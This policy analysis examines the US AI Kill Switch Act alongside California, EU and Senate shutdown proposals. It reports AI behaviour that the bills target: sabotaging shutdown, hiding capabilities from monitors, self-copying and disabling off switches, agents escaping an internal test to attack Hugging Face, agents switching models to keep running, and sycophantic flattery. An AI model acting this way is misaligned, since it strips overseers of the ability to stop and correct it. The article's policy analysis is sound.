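### Four abilities and an emergency order

Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

1. stop *inference*, the computation by which a trained model produces its output;
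2. end users' access to the system;
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
4. shut the system down.

The bill doesn't define the fourth ability or explain how it differs from the first. The difference matters for agents because programs an agent has already started can keep running without inference. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software that acts autonomously by using AI, so a full shutdown should also stop agent software on the company's own computers. Whether it would apply to an agent on a customer's computer is much less clear.

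The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, reducing its computing power or disabling one capability. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) lists throttling among the abilities that companies must have, but the bill would only require the Secretary to consider it. The same is true of moving dependent services to a backup system or to an earlier version of the model (a rollback).

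The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a *covered incident* has occurred. An incident qualifies if the system:

- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- behaves in an unintended way that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of damage;
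- pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a *loss-of-control scenario*. Examples are changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The company would carry out the order itself, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. If the Secretary did not reply, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force during this period. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days.

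Ordinary violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. For the largest companies even the higher penalty may be too small:

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion

A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would lose less by paying the daily penalty than by switching the system off. The Attorney General could also take the company to court, which would probably be a stronger threat than the penalty.

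### Stopping a model but keeping it

A company under an emergency order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data recorded automatically while the model ran. The bill therefore provides for shutdown without a memory wipe. This keeps the evidence for investigators and lets the company reverse a mistaken shutdown, but somebody could steal the stored weights. The bill doesn't mention an agent's saved notes and files, so a company could comply and still lose a poisoned memory that caused the incident.

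A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI, and companies that broke the ban could have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Destroying a model's weights prevents the company from restarting it, but also destroys evidence that investigators may still need.

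The AI Kill Switch Act has no rule for ending an emergency order. It also does not require the company to find and repair the cause before restarting the same weights, so whether a reset meets the sixth condition for removing the danger depends on what the Secretary writes into each order.

### A test that escapes

Lieu's office gives OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as a reason for the bill, but the bill might not apply to it. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where *red-teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal cybersecurity test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out this gap and adds that the bill covers systems offered to others, while OpenAI had not released the model.

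The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion ends when an agent leaves that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown would argue that the test was still in progress. The objection about release is weaker, because the bill defines a covered system only by the cost of computing. A company that qualifies through its released models may therefore have duties for its unreleased ones too.

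The version of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why the bill fits the attack poorly. The date also weakens the claim in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident. Congress could close the gap by specifying that a test stops counting as structured testing once the system acts on computers or people outside the authorised environment.

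Even with that change, a government order would have come too late to stop the attack, which was over before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they learn of it. An emergency order is more useful when the danger is ongoing and the company refuses to act. In a fast incident, the company's own ability to stop the system matters more.

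### A model that anyone can download

According to his office, Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though these models might later become part of an alert system.

A company that publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model could still meet the revenue test. It would then have to be able to shut down its own service, but doing so would not stop downloaded copies. The requirement might not apply to smaller hosts. If ten unrelated companies each earned $100 million from the same open-weight model, none would reach the $500 million threshold, even though their combined revenue would be $1 billion.

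Copies of a model can also spread without the developer's consent. Semafor reports that AI models might copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the off switch, and that models have already been caught trying all three. Under the bill, a model that gained unauthorised access to its own weights could trigger an emergency order. The order would stop the copies the company controls, but someone would still have to find the others.

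An agent may not even need a copy of its original model to keep running. The law professor Thinh Nguyen explains in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that the software around a model, which can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code, can switch to another company's model if it loses the first. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stops. That is true of a guarantee, but it overstates the practical problem. A shutdown order to one company could still slow or weaken an agent, because the replacement model might be less capable or refuse the task, and its provider could block the account. To stop the agent, officials might have to contact several companies at once, and the bill has no procedure for that.

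### Earlier promises and European rules

Sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set limits on the severe risks their models could pose, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. No regulator enforces these promises, and they don't require a mechanism for stopping a model that is already running, though some news reports called them a kill switch.

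Later that year, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have legally required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". This included stopping a model's training and every copy under the developer's control, but not published copies that the developer couldn't shut down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), was that it targeted all large models regardless of risk instead of risky models of every size. The federal bill is open to the same objection, since its thresholds are also based on size.

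The European Union's AI Act bases its off-switch requirement on how a system is used. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, including some that employers use to choose staff and some that help run water or electricity supplies. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate, interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure and bring them to a halt "in a safe state".

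Article 14 calls for a halt in a safe state, a matter the US bill largely leaves to later rules. If an AI system adjusts the pumps in a water network, cutting its power could leave a valve in the wrong position. A halt in a safe state might instead keep the pumps running at a fixed setting until a person takes over. The provider has to work this out in advance. However, Article 14 doesn't give a government the power to order a shutdown, and it doesn't apply to a general-purpose model merely because the model is powerful.

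Article 14 doesn't apply yet because an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies sooner, from 20 January 2027. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that ends the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. A humanoid robot that falls on somebody when it loses power would have trouble meeting that requirement. The regulation also requires that people be able to correct machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, at all times, to keep them safe. This goes beyond an emergency stop, which leaves learned behaviour in place.

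### Proposals in the Senate and in California

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, tried to pass a simpler bill on 16 September 2026. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but let the company decide whether to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

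Paul's objection is somewhat persuasive against a broad mandate but less so against the House bill, whose thresholds exclude most specialised software. Kennedy himself told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for regulating AI (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026).

Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch two days after Kennedy's attempt. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend, among other things, how to require one. California's existing law, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not give the state power to shut down a model.

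The agencies' report proposes such a power. Officials could order a halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate. The proposal does more than the federal bill to make a restart safe, although an order could end before the investigation found the cause.

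CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain its own system. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and they would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the proposed oversight covers training and development as well as deployment. It would therefore be better suited to cases in which a model escapes during testing.

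Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could also apply to models before their release. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). As introduced, it would also bar states from adding certain duties, such as audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that in November one of the bill's sponsors published a summary of a revised version that would keep more protective state laws.

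At the end of November 2026, none of the American proposals was law.

| Measure | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | A promise not to develop or deploy models that are too risky | Voluntary since May 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | Ability to shut down models, including during training | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Emergency stops on most machines | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
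| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight, with a halt in a safe state | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut down, and federal emergency orders | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, and federal power to suspend development | Introduced in the House in July 2026; revision announced |
| AI Emergency Button Act | A switch that the company controls | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026 |
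| California recommendations | State emergency orders and demonstrations of shutdown | Not binding; need a new law |

Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill in the last weeks before the newly elected members take over in January 2027. If it doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it. California legislators can propose new bills from 7 December, and the state's next governor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with them on the recommendations.

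### When other services depend on the model

If the government ordered a model shut down, companies that use it to answer customers, check payments or write software would lose those functions. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) lists this as a concern for businesses. If a hospital, its supplier and its emergency hotline all rely on the same model, one order could disable all three, making the safety measure a source of common-cause failure.

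The federal bill only partly addresses the harm that a shutdown itself might do. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rule, but an emergency order only has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Lawmakers could add harm from the shutdown to that test. They could also require operators of essential services to keep a backup that doesn't use the same model. An earlier version from the same company is a weaker backup because it may share the fault and probably runs on the same computers.

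The graduated measures should help, since officials could disable a model's ability to run code while still letting it answer questions. But finding the dangerous capability takes time, and in a fast-moving incident officials may trust only a full shutdown.

### Misuse of a shutdown power

A control that stops a model everywhere at once would attract attackers, who could use it to disrupt every service that depends on the model. Under the federal bill, the government would have no direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, so someone who broke into a government computer could not switch a model off from there. An attacker would have to forge an order or get into the company's own systems. Companies could guard against both by requiring two people to confirm a full shutdown. But each confirmation delays a genuine stop, which is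 why factory robots need only one press of a button to stop.

Governments could misuse the power too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the measure was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He offers no evidence for that estimate, but the bill's definitions are broad enough to justify some concern. Under the bill, a system that pursues an unintended goal meets the definition of a loss-of-control scenario, however little harm it causes. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 might have qualified, because the model pursued users' approval in a way OpenAI had not intended.

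The bill's safeguards mostly take effect after the shutdown. The Secretary has to consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement, and the first appeal goes back to the Secretary. California's proposal has better safeguards because it requires the least restrictive measure and expressly lets a developer ask a court to suspend the order.

The government could still shut down AI models without the bill. Lieu's office says that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. A specific law with reports to Congress and deadlines for appeals would be easier to supervise than an export law adapted for this purpose. Kennedy's approach avoids government misuse, but it leaves the decision to the company that would lose revenue from a shutdown.

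### Proving that the switch works

The federal bill would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" but sets no time limit, maximum failure rate or test. The government would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. CISA would have to publish voluntary standards within 180 days of enactment, three months after the binding rule is due.

Nobody yet has a generally accepted test to put into a law that requires an off switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

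Thierer warns that a legal standard could create a "false baseline of safety", with companies doing only the minimum. This is a good argument against a vague requirement, but one with measured results would be harder to satisfy only on paper. For example, a law could require companies to run stand-down drills and report the results, including failures, to the regulator. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on the governance blog Bureau of AI, similarly recommends that organisations document who can disable a system, how long it takes and which other services fail as a result.

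California will soon have organisations that could supervise such drills. A law taking effect on 1 January 2027 sets up a framework for independent bodies that assess AI systems, according to the Office of Sen. McNerney, but developers can choose whether to take part. The state's new recommendations would make independent testing compulsory. Under the federal bill as written, by contrast, OpenAI could have claimed on 20 September that it had the required capability, because staff eventually stopped the run by hand after the automatic stop failed.
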